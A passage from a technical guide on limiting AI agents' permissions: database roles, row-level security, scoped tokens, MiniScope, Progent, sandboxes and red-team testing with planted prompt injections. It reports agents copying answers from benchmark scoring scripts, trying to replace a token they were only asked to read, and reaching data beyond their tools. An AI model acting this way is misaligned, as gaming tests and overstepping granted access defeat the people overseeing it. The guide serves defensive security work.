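  ON orders TO get_order_tool;

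GRANT SELECT (order_id, line_number, product_name,
              quantity, unit_price)
  ON order_items TO get_order_tool;
```

The list_my_orders tool gets its own role, which can read five columns of the orders table. If a developer accidentally adds payment details to either query, the database rejects that query. Neither role can update or delete an order.

Not every database service supports this. *Railway's security incident* (Datta, 2026) reports that anyone with a Prisma Postgres connection string can read and write the whole database, because the password in that string can't be restricted to certain tables or made read-only. A team using such a service has to rely on other layers of protection.

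### Row-level security

The get_order role can still read those columns for all 200,000 orders. Row-level security restricts the rows by attaching a condition to the table, which the database then adds to each query:

```sql
ALTER TABLE orders ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
ALTER TABLE order_items ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

CREATE POLICY own_orders ON orders
  FOR SELECT TO get_order_tool, list_my_orders_tool
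  USING (customer_id = current_setting('app.customer_id', true));

CREATE POLICY own_items ON order_items
  FOR SELECT TO get_order_tool
  USING (order_id IN (SELECT order_id FROM orders));
```

Before each query, the shop's server takes the customer's number from the login session and gives it to the database, within the same transaction:

```sql
SELECT set_config('app.customer_id', $1, true);
```

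The final "true" makes the setting expire with the transaction, so the next customer's query can't inherit it.

Suppose customer 501 asks about order 2377, which belongs to customer 902. The customer numbers don't match, so the database hides the order. The second policy hides the order's items too, because it allows only items from orders visible to the role. The policies work even if a developer has accidentally removed the customer condition from get_order. If the server doesn't set a customer number, the query returns nothing.

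PostgreSQL doesn't apply these policies to superusers or, by default, to the table's owner, so the tools must not connect as either. Other roles can't access any rows without a policy. The shop therefore has to write policies for its warehouse and accounting software before it turns the feature on.

This design would be unsafe if the model could run arbitrary SQL, because it could call set_config itself, enter another customer's number and read that customer's orders. The shop's fixed queries prevent this.

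### Token scopes

The write tools go through the admin interface. The shop replaces their shared admin account with a separate token for each tool. The interface rejects any request outside that token's scopes, so a bug in request_refund can't cancel an order.

*Beyond OAuth* (2026) points out that scopes usually specify a type of operation, such as making a transfer, but not its target. The receiving server therefore can't distinguish the transfer a user wanted from any other transfer the scope allows.

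A scope for updating orders would similarly let change_delivery_address alter all 25 fields, including the price. The shop therefore builds an endpoint that changes only the address and gives the tool a scope for that endpoint alone. The token still works for every customer's order, so the shop must separately restrict whose address the tool can change.

### Acting with the user's own rights

An agent can act with the rights of the user it serves instead of through a shared account. This helps with the confused deputy problem, because a customer can't use the agent to reach an order they couldn't open themselves.

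OAuth has several extensions that can help limit a tool's credentials. According to *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026), token exchange can represent one party acting for another, resource indicators restrict a token to a particular service, and Rich Authorization Requests add structured details about what the user has authorised.

The shop can use customers' own permissions for viewing orders, changing addresses and cancelling, since customers can already do these things on its website. Customers can't issue their own refunds, so the request_refund tool has to use the shop's authority, which makes its limits especially important.

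A user's rights can also be broader than the task requires. If a manager can edit every order, an assistant with all the manager's rights can too, even when the task involves only one order. The shop should limit the assistant's rights to what the task needs.

Sub-agents need similar limits. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes CapScope, which sets a ceiling on a coding agent's authority before the agent reads any text from the repository. The agent can request authority for a sub-agent, but only within that ceiling.

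### Checks in the receiving system

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited several agent frameworks and found that they let developers choose an agent's tools but don't authorise each call by default. An agent with a refund tool could therefore call it with any order number or amount unless the developer added a check.

*Authorization Architectures* compares six places to put such checks. Software near the model has more information about the task, but an agent may be able to bypass it. Checks in the service that receives the request are harder to bypass, but they can often identify only whose credential was used.

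The shop gets the benefits of both by sending its order system the customer's verified identity and, for cancellations, a record of the button click. The order system itself then checks the three facts that authorise a cancellation. It also enforces the refund limits, so a bug in the tool can't raise the €2,000 daily ceiling. The tool can keep its own checks to give the agent helpful error messages.

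These checks can still miss harm that comes from combining several permitted calls. For example, an assistant that can read a person's calendar, location and email might work out something that none of them reveals alone.

### MiniScope: finding the smallest set of permissions

The shop can set permissions by hand because its agent has only seven tools. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) automates this for assistants that connect to services such as Gmail and Slack. It finds the narrowest OAuth scopes that allow the agent's planned calls.

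MiniScope first builds a hierarchy of scopes from each service's documentation. It treats one scope as broader than another if the first allows everything the second does and more. Scope names can be misleading. For example, Outlook's Mail.Read looks like a narrower version of Mail.ReadWrite but isn't. A call may also have several possible scopes, as 24 of Google Calendar's 37 methods do.

MiniScope then solves this problem:

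minimise Σ cost(v) × x(v), with every planned call covered by a chosen scope

Here x(v) is 1 if the system chooses scope v and 0 if it doesn't, and the cost is the number of methods the scope allows. Suppose a plan needs three calls. One scope allows five methods and covers two of the calls, another allows four and covers the third, and a broad scope allows 20 and covers all three. MiniScope chooses the two narrow scopes because their total cost is 9, compared with 20 for the broad one.

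The user can refuse the permissions or allow them once, for the session, or always. MiniScope checks every call against what the user granted and only then attaches the user's real credentials. The agent never receives those credentials, a restriction that would have helped at PocketOS.

Zhu and colleagues compared MiniScope with asking a language model to choose the permissions, using invented requests for ten real applications with 32 to 247 methods each. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash found the smallest set of permissions needed 70–83% of the time, and two open models did so 20–34% of the time. MiniScope added 1–6% to the agent's running time. For tasks involving several applications, the average time was 5.2 seconds with MiniScope and 20.5 seconds when GPT-5 chose the permissions.

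They also found six connectors in ChatGPT and Claude that requested more access than their tools needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector advertised only reading emails, but requested permission to modify and delete them. Its permissions covered 50 methods when 32 would have been enough. OpenAI and Anthropic may have changed these settings since.

In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, users had to confirm between 18% and 60% of requests, depending on how cautious they were.

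The study didn't measure how many attacks MiniScope stops. MiniScope can't stop an attack that uses a permission the user has already granted, such as sending an email to the wrong person. Its definition of "smallest" is also debatable, because a scope that allows one destructive method counts as smaller than a scope that allows ten harmless ones. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether there is always a single best answer.

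### Progent: rules for each call

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses rules that cover a tool's inputs as well as its name. For example, a rule can allow an agent to send Slack messages only to Alice. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows, and a rule that forbids a call overrides one that allows it.

A language model writes the first rules from the user's request before the agent reads any outside content. It can propose changes as the agent learns more, which creates the risk that an injected instruction will loosen the rules.

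The current version of Progent uses a solver, a program that can prove logical statements, to check each change. If A(P) is the set of calls that the old rules allow and A(P′) is the set that the new rules allow, Progent applies the change automatically only when:

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Without approval, the new rules can't allow anything the old rules didn't. Limiting Slack messages to Alice needs no approval, but adding a tool for sending email does. Approval can come from a person or an automatic setting. In the AgentDojo tests, only 6% of changes required approval.

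| Test with GPT-4o | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| AgentDojo, no defence | 39.9% |
| AgentDojo, first rules only | 2.5% |
| AgentDojo, every change approved automatically | 1.0% |
| AgentDojo, careful human review | 0% |
| Agent Security Bench, no defence | 70.3% |
| Agent Security Bench, every change approved automatically | 3.9% |

Agents completed about as many legitimate tasks with Progent as without it. Automatically approving changes to the rules worked better than keeping the first rules, probably because most changes made them stricter. Progent also reduced the success rate of attacks on Claude Sonnet 4, a model that was already more resistant to attacks, from 6.8% to 0.5%.

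The 0% result depends on reviewers who refuse unrestricted payments and recognise malicious addresses. Shi and colleagues also left out two attacks that persuade the agent to recommend a different hotel, because Progent isn't designed to stop attacks that use only calls the task permits.

Progent can run as a proxy between an agent and its MCP servers, which requires no changes to the agent. But in this mode it doesn't control built-in tools that bypass MCP. A coding agent with a built-in shell could still find a token and use it, as Cursor did. Developers can control these tools too by adding Progent to the agent's own code.

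### Are policies too hard to write?

Zhu and colleagues object that writing correct policies requires expertise. They also raise the problem that the right policy can depend on what the user has just asked for, as in the earlier GitLab example. A strict policy blocks legitimate work, while a loose one provides little protection.

MiniScope reuses permissions that services have already defined, but these are often too broad. Progent has a model write more precise rules for each task, but someone still has to decide when to expand them. *Beyond OAuth* proposes PAuth, which derives permission for specific operations from the user's request. In tests that included AgentDojo, PAuth allowed every legitimate task and blocked every malicious call. However, *Authorization Architectures* warns that a request can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated request may lead to broader permissions than the user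 intended.

Another approach is to fix the maximum permissions for each role and then narrow them for each task. Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* combines these maximums with a task classifier and rules that forbid dangerous combinations of permissions. A team writes each role's maximum only once, and it limits the damage if the classifier makes a mistake.

This seems like the most practical choice for the shop's staff assistant, whose tasks vary. The shop could let the assistant edit orders but never delete customer accounts, then narrow its access further for each request. The customer-facing agent needs only a simpler policy, made up of a few database permissions, four narrow tokens and the checks in the order system.

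## Measuring the cost in usefulness and deciding when a general tool is better

The shop's narrow tools leave some customers waiting. The seven tools can't handle 300 database queries and 160 changes found in the old logs, so requests like these now go to staff. At five minutes each, they would take staff about 38 hours over three months. Other teams have lost much more by narrowing their agents' tools, and some have gone back to general ones.

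### The case for a general tool

Narrow tools cover only the requests that somebody foresaw. In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026) gave agents 729 tasks on the business platforms ServiceNow, GitLab and ERPNext. Some agents used publicly available MCP servers, while others used a terminal to call the platforms' interfaces directly. Depending on the model, agents with MCP tools completed 33–39% of the tasks and agents with a terminal completed 73–79%. When asked to order an iPad Pro, an agent with MCP tools found it in the catalogue but had no tool for ordering, so it filed a support ticket instead and failed the task.

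The ServiceNow server offered 83 tools, but 210 of the 330 ServiceNow tasks needed something none of them could do. Even on the tasks that every kind of agent could in principle do, agents with MCP tools completed only 52–60%, partly because the tools let them fill in only some of a record's fields.

Bechard and colleagues also tested an agent with a single tool, api_call, which sends any request to the platform. This agent had no terminal, but it completed 73.5% of tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 79.2% with Claude Opus 4.6, about the same as the terminal agents. It also cost less than half as much as the agents with MCP tools. api_call is almost identical to admin_request, which the shop has just deleted.

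Narrow tools also need upkeep. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, started with a separate MCP server for each product. But its interface has more than 2,500 endpoints, and according to Carey in *Code Mode*, no set of hand-maintained servers could keep up.

Narrow tools can hold back a capable model even when they are designed for the task. In *Is Bash All You Need?*, Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026) built 60 tools for the tasks in a simulated software company. Agents with these tools scored about 45%, while agents with only a shell scored 67–69%. On a second set of tasks, from banking, consulting and law, the shell's advantage was five to seven points. A shell lets the model loop over many items in one command. In the simulated company, agents with only the 60 tools repeated an identical call 16.2% of the time, compared with 0.3% for agents with a shell.

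Agents with both the shell and the 60 narrow tools scored no better than agents with the shell alone. Keeping a broad tool beside narrow ones also creates a risk that agents will use the broad one unnecessarily. Yang and colleagues measured how often this happens and found some of the highest rates in infrastructure tasks, where a mistake can take down a whole service.

#### What these comparisons leave out

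This is good evidence that a general tool can make an agent more useful, but weaker evidence that the shop should restore admin_request. The ServiceNow server covered about a third of its tasks, while the shop's tools cover about 97% of the relevant calls in its logs. Neither study planted attacks in what the agents read.

A shell also gives an agent more ways to finish a task, including unwanted ones. During development, Mak and colleagues found agents with shells copying answers from the benchmark's public scoring scripts and reading the simulated coworkers' files instead of asking the coworkers. They blocked both shortcuts before the final runs. In Bechard and colleagues' tests, terminal agents attempted changes in nine of 465 tasks that asked only for information, compared with two of 466 for agents with MCP tools. These numbers are too small to establish a difference (p ≈ 0.06). In one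 case, the task was to read an access token for a news feed, and three of the four models tried to replace the token.

A long list of specific tools isn't necessarily safe, either. On 12 ServiceNow tasks, agents used one of their MCP tools to create a script that ran on ServiceNow's own servers, and so reached data that none of the tools exposed. That tool looked specific but was generic. Bechard and colleagues conclude that the credential matters more than the choice of tools. Limited credentials are essential, as PocketOS learned, but a credential alone can't express a rule such as the shop's €50 limit on automatic refunds.

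Specific tools can be more useful than general ones. *TheMCPCompany* (Esfandiarpoor, Bach and colleagues, 2025) used an extended version of the same simulated company. Agents that received the right specific tools for each task scored 13.79 points higher than agents with a text-based browser and cost 54% less. When agents had to find the tools among more than 18,000, the scoring advantage shrank to 5.39 points.

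Research on scientific software suggests that much of the difference in performance between specialised and general agents depends on how much of the task the specialised tools cover. In *SciVisAgentBench* (2026), an agent with MCP tools for displaying biological images beat the general coding agents Claude Code and Codex and used far fewer tokens, because its tools covered most of what the tasks required. When tasks went beyond their tools, such specialised agents could fail or resort to trial and error. *Exploring LLM Agent Designs and Interaction Modalities for Scientific Visualization* (2026) found that Codex completed every task, while two specialised agents completed 45% to 51%. But Codex used about 775,000 input tokens per task, compared with about 8,000 for one of the specialised agents.

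Specialised agents also do well when the steps are fixed in advance. In *Beyond Generalist LLMs* (2026), a specialist system made 1.27 tool-call errors per run on prescribed workflows, compared with about 3.2 for two general coding agents.

### How Vercel replaced 17 tools with two

The web hosting company Vercel has an internal agent called d0, which answers employees' questions about company data by writing SQL. Vercel's *We removed 80% of our agent's tools* describes the original version, which had 17 tools, including SearchSchema, JoinPathFinder and SyntaxValidator. The developers had to add a patch for every unusual question and make readjustments for every new model, and they were spending more time on this than on improving the agent.

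Vercel replaced 16 of the agent's tools with one that runs shell commands. The agent uses it to search a folder of files that define the company's business measures and explain how its tables fit together. Vercel kept the other original tool, ExecuteSQL, and compared the two versions of the agent on five queries.

| | 17 tools | Shell and SQL |
|---|---|---|
| Successful queries | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
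| Average time | 274.8 seconds | 77.4 seconds |
| Average tokens | About 102,000 | About 61,000 |
| Average steps | About 12 | About 7 |

Five queries per version are too few to tell whether the success rates differ. With only one failure in ten runs, one version had to score 4 of 5 and the other 5 of 5, even if the two were equally good. Fisher's exact test, which calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least this large, therefore gives p = 1. If the same rates had held over 30 queries each (24 successes against 30), p would be about 0.02. A perfect score on five queries is also compatible with a true success rate as low as 55%, since 0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05.

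The difference in speed is more convincing. The query that failed took the old version 724 seconds, more than half of its total time, and the new version 141 seconds. Without that query, the new version is still 2.6 times as fast, averaging about 62 seconds compared with 163. The figures for steps are inconsistent, however. The failed query took 100 steps, which alone would bring the average for five queries to at least 20. Vercel may have used a median or left the failure out.

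Vercel's experience provides little evidence about restricting what an agent can do, because the old version could already run SQL. Most of the deleted tools helped the model find information, plan a query or present the answer. A capable model could do this without them, so they mainly hindered it. Deleting get_order's check on the customer's identity, by contrast, would remove a restriction on what the agent can do.

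The conditions were also favourable. The agent's job was to read data for employees, and its shell ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment that held copies of the documentation. In an announcement for a talk about d0, Vercel describes the agent's access to its data warehouse as a read-only schema. Vercel credits the result to documentation that was already clear and consistent, and warns that a team with undocumented tables and confusing names would just get bad queries faster.

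### Shell or SQL?

General tools differ among themselves too. Ankur Goyal of Braintrust, a company that sells software for testing AI systems, compared three ways of answering questions about issues and proposed code changes on GitHub. Goyal (2026), in *Testing if "bash is all you need"*, reports these initial results:

| Agent's tools | Accuracy | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL queries on a database | 100% | $0.51 | 45 seconds |
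| Shell commands on files | 52.7% | $3.34 | 401 seconds |
| Searching and reading files | 63.0% | $3.89 | 126 seconds |

The shell agent wrote sophisticated commands, but some timed out because they had to check 68,000 files. Braintrust and Vercel then reviewed the results together, sped up the shell tool, fixed a data-loading error and corrected five questions whose expected answers were wrong or ambiguous. The gap narrowed considerably, although Goyal doesn't give the new scores.

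An agent with both SQL and a shell was the most reliable. It ran a query and then checked the answer by searching the files, which used about twice as many tokens as SQL alone. Similarly, d0 uses the shell to understand the data and SQL to retrieve it.

Snowflake, which makes the data warehouse that d0 queries, has also removed a layer between the model and the data. Its agents used to pass each question to a separate service that wrote the SQL. Since April 2026, the agents have written the SQL themselves. Snowflake's *Improved SQL generation in Cortex Agents* (2026) says this is faster and more accurate but gives no figures.

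Snowflake's agents give the model more freedom to write queries than the older service did, but they still work from semantic views, which define a company's tables and measures in business terms. When Snowflake (2026) recommended in August that customers move to the agents, it kept those views and the queries that customers had already verified.

Vendors' tests can make free SQL look easier than it is. To compare free SQL with agreed definitions, dbt Labs' *Semantic Layer vs Text-to-SQL* (2026) put the entire database schema into the model's context, which isn't practical for larger datasets.

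### Letting the agent write code over narrow tools

A team can also let the model write programs but limit the tools those programs can call. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* gives the example of finding which employees exceeded their travel budget. The agent has tools for listing a team, getting one person's expenses and looking up a budget. For a team of 20, calling the tools one at a time would put more than 2,000 expense items into the model's context. Instead, the model writes a short program that calls the tools, adds up the expenses and returns only the names of those who overspent, with the amounts.

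Anthropic calls this programmatic tool calling and reports that it reduced token use by 37% on complex research tasks. The developer marks each tool that code may call. The program can combine those tools in ways nobody planned, but every outside effect comes from one of them. If the shop's agent called request_refund in a loop, the same limits would still apply.

Programmatic calling seems to reduce accuracy little, if at all. Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, found that it matched or beat ordinary tool calls with 11 of 14 models. In Mak and colleagues' tests, it gained 3.5 points in the simulated company, made no detectable difference on the professional tasks, and used fewer tokens in both. It still scored 21 points below the shell in the simulated company and eight points below it on the professional tasks. Mak and colleagues recommend the shell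 where a team can isolate it, and programmatic calling where security rules require a fixed list of tools.

Cloudflare offers two designs that look similar but differ greatly in what an agent can access. One, described in *Code Mode MCP server patterns*, wraps an existing set of tools in a single tool for running code. The other has a search tool for searching a description of Cloudflare's whole interface, and an execute tool for running code that can send a request to any endpoint. According to Carey, the second design takes up about 1,000 tokens, compared with 1.17 million if each endpoint had its own tool.

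The second design is a generic tool, despite its short tool list. The access token limits what the agent can do, and the user selects the token's permissions when connecting. This arrangement is reasonable for an engineer who manages a large and changing system. The shop would gain little from either design, because its agent mostly makes single calls that return a few rows. Anthropic lists quick lookups like these among the cases where running code helps least.

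### What a sandbox limits

Any design that runs code written by a model needs a sandbox. Cloudflare's has no file system and no environment variables (settings in which developers often store passwords), and it blocks direct requests to the internet. A sandbox protects the machine and its surroundings, but the code can still do harm through any connection it is allowed to use.

| What could go wrong | Does a sandbox help? |
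|---|---|
| Code searches the computer for passwords | Yes, if nobody has put any inside the sandbox |
| Code sends data to an attacker's website | Yes, if the sandbox blocks outside connections |
| Code runs forever or uses up the memory | Yes, if the sandbox sets limits |
| Code deletes records through a connection it is allowed to use | No |
| The agent reveals private data in its reply | No |
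| A valid query gives the wrong answer | No |

In d0, for example, the shell runs in the sandbox but SQL runs in the data warehouse, so the sandbox wouldn't stop d0 from deleting tables if its database account allowed it. Cloudflare warns developers that "code execution does not replace authorization" and tells them to check permissions in the tools themselves or in the function that sends the code's requests.

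Like MiniScope, that function can also add the credential, so the agent never receives it. Bechard and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement for agents with a terminal, although their test system left the credentials where the agent could read them. They consider a list of permitted shell commands a weak defence. The curl command, which sends web requests, gives access to the platform's entire interface, and an agent without curl can write a short script to do the same.

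Files kept from one task to the next create another risk. If an agent saves notes for later use, an injected instruction could end up in them and affect a different user's task. The simplest precaution is to start each conversation with an empty sandbox. Running sandboxes is extra work, and Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* advises weighing that work against the savings, which were 148,000 of 150,000 tokens in its example.

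### Testing both tool sets

A team can measure how much usefulness it loses with its new tools by running the old and new tool sets on the same tasks with the same model. Published benchmarks can't provide this measurement.

1. **Collect real tasks.** The shop takes 150 at random from its logged conversations and adds 50 awkward ones, such as guest orders, orders with more than 50 products, customers who change their minds halfway, and questions that no tool covers.
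2. **Write down the correct outcome, including what must stay the same.** One of Bechard and colleagues' agents created two records when the task asked for one, and still passed, because the test only looked for a matching record. A person should also check the expected answers, given how many Braintrust had to correct.
3. **Run each task on a fresh copy of the shop's systems.** The expected answers must be somewhere the agent can't reach.
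4. **Repeat the tasks with different customers, orders and amounts.** With Opus 4.6, Bechard and colleagues' terminal agent completed 79% of the individual ServiceNow tasks, but it handled all ten variants of a task for only 41% of task types.

For each run, the team records five things.

| Measure | What to count |
|---|---|
| Completion | Tasks with the right outcome and no other changes |
| Over-blocking | Legitimate tasks that failed because the agent lacked a tool or permission |
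| Wrong calls | Calls to the wrong tool, or with the wrong order or amount |
| Cost | Tokens, waiting time and minutes of staff time |
| Attacks | Harmful calls that the server carried out |

The team has to read the failed runs to separate over-blocking from ordinary mistakes by the model. It should also look for access that the task didn't need. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) points out that fixed permissions can withhold access that a task needs and still grant sensitive access that it doesn't.

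Suppose the shop gets these results:

| Tasks completed | Old tools | New tools |
|---|---|---|
| 150 ordinary tasks | 142 | 148 |
| 50 awkward tasks | 44 | 26 |
| All 200 | 186 (93%) | 174 (87%) |

The old tools appear to be better, but only because a quarter of the test tasks are awkward. If such tasks make up 4% of the shop's real conversations, the expected completion rate for the new tools is:

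0.96 × (148 ÷ 150) + 0.04 × (26 ÷ 50) ≈ 97%

The same calculation gives 94% for the old tools. The new tools are better for most customers and much worse for a few, and the shop needs to know both.

Because both tool sets attempt the same tasks, the team can ignore tasks where they did equally well or badly. Suppose the new tools completed six ordinary tasks that the old ones failed, and the old tools completed none that the new ones failed. If the two sets were equally good, all six differences would favour the same set with a probability of 2 × (½)⁶, or about 3%. This calculation, known as McNemar's exact test, assumes that the tasks are independent, so the team should first combine the results from variants of the same task into one.

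To test whether the agent resists attacks, the team plants instructions everywhere it reads text that outsiders can influence, including delivery addresses, tracking updates and the chat. The attacks should target each write tool and other customers' data. When an attack fails, someone should rewrite it and try again, as a real attacker would.

The team should also replace the model with a script that makes every call an attacker could want, as in the seL4 experiment described earlier. This shows how much damage the server would allow if a model followed every injected instruction, whereas the ordinary attacks show how often the current model follows one.

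### What no successful attacks can show

Suppose the shop makes 240 attempts and sees no harmful calls. The true rate could still be above zero. If each attempt has a probability p of causing a harmful call, the chance of seeing none in n independent attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that has at least a 5% chance of producing such a clean result is the solution to:

(1 − p)²⁴⁰ = 0.05

This gives p ≈ 3 ÷ 240 = 1.25%. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three. It works for any large number of trials because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. At a rate of 1.25%, an attacker who tried 100 times would have a 72% chance of succeeding at least once. To bring the upper limit down to 0.1%, the shop would need 3,000 attempts without a harmful call.

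The attempts also have to be independent. The gating benchmark described earlier made 240 attempts per model, using three wordings of an injection in each of 80 tasks. If the three wordings tend to succeed or fail together, the benchmark has only 80 independent trials, and the limit is 3 ÷ 80 = 3.75%. A real attacker also looks for attacks that work instead of choosing them at random, and no sample of test attacks can rule out that such an attack exists.

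The shop's €150 daily limit on automatic refunds per customer doesn't have this problem, because it holds whatever the model does.

### How to choose

A general tool is useful mainly because it can handle varied requests. Its risk depends on what the agent could change or reveal with it, and on who can influence the agent.

| Question | Favours a general tool | Favours narrow tools |
|---|---|---|
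| How varied are the requests? | People keep asking for new things | A few kinds of request make up nearly all of them |
| Can the team undo the worst change? | The agent only reads, or works on a copy | The agent can pay, send or permanently delete |
| How sensitive is the data? | Public, or open to everyone who uses the agent | Personal data or passwords that some users may not see |
| Whose text does the agent read? | Only text from people the team trusts | Text from customers, emails or the web |

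The team should first consider how much the requests vary. If a few kinds of request make up nearly all the work, the team should build narrow tools for them, since a general tool would add risk for little benefit. If the requests vary widely and the other three answers also favour a general tool, the team can use one, provided that any code runs in a sandbox and the tool's credential is limited to the job.

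Teams often have varied requests but one or more unfavourable answers, and they should then try to change the conditions before giving up the general tool. A coding agent can work on a copy of the code and have a person approve the result. A data agent can query a database without names and addresses. If an agent must read text from strangers, it shouldn't have both private data and a way to send it out. Where the team can't change the conditions, it should use narrow tools and send requests those tools can't handle to people.

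The shop ends up with a different answer for each of its agents.

| Agent | Requests | Main risk | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer support | Few kinds | Refunds, private data, text from strangers | Narrow tools |
| Staff assistant | Varied | Changes to customers' records | Many narrow tools, with previews that staff confirm |
| Sales analysis for managers | Very varied | Wrong answers | Free SQL on a limited copy of the data |

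The shop's new sales agent answers managers' questions, such as which products sold best in the rain. Nobody could write a query for each question in advance. The shop gives the agent a read-only copy of its sales data without names, addresses or any text written by customers, which leaves an attacker nowhere to hide an instruction and little to steal. The agent can still misread the data, so the shop also defines terms like "sales" and "returns" in writing and lets managers see the SQL behind each answer.

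### A route for requests that no tool covers

The support agent needs something to do when it can't help. Without a proper route, it might invent an answer or misuse a tool, like the agent that filed a support ticket when it couldn't order the iPad. The shop therefore adds an eighth tool:

```python
def pass_to_staff(topic, session):  # topic: one of eight fixed choices
    ticket = find_open_ticket(session.id)
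    if ticket is None:
        ticket = save_ticket(
            customer_id=session.customer_id,
            topic=topic,
            transcript=session.transcript,  # for a person to read
            refused_calls=session.refused_calls,
        )
    return f"Staff will reply within one working day. Reference: {ticket.number}"
```

The code allows one open ticket per conversation, so a manipulated agent can't flood the staff with requests. It also keeps the transcript away from the staff assistant, because an instruction hidden in a customer's message would otherwise reach an agent with more powerful tools. A staff member reads the conversation and decides what to ask the assistant to do.

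The log of refused calls helps the team tell a missing tool from a rule that is too strict. If the agent keeps trying to change the address on orders the warehouse has packed, the rule against this is working as intended. If it keeps failing to refund orders the courier has lost, the team may need to add an exception to the rule that only delivered orders qualify for refunds.

Once a month, the team counts the tickets by topic. Suppose 30 a month are about gift-card balances and each takes five minutes. A new query that handles them would save two and a half hours a month, so if it takes a day to build and test, it would save more time than it took after just over three months. Staff can keep handling a request that comes up twice a year.
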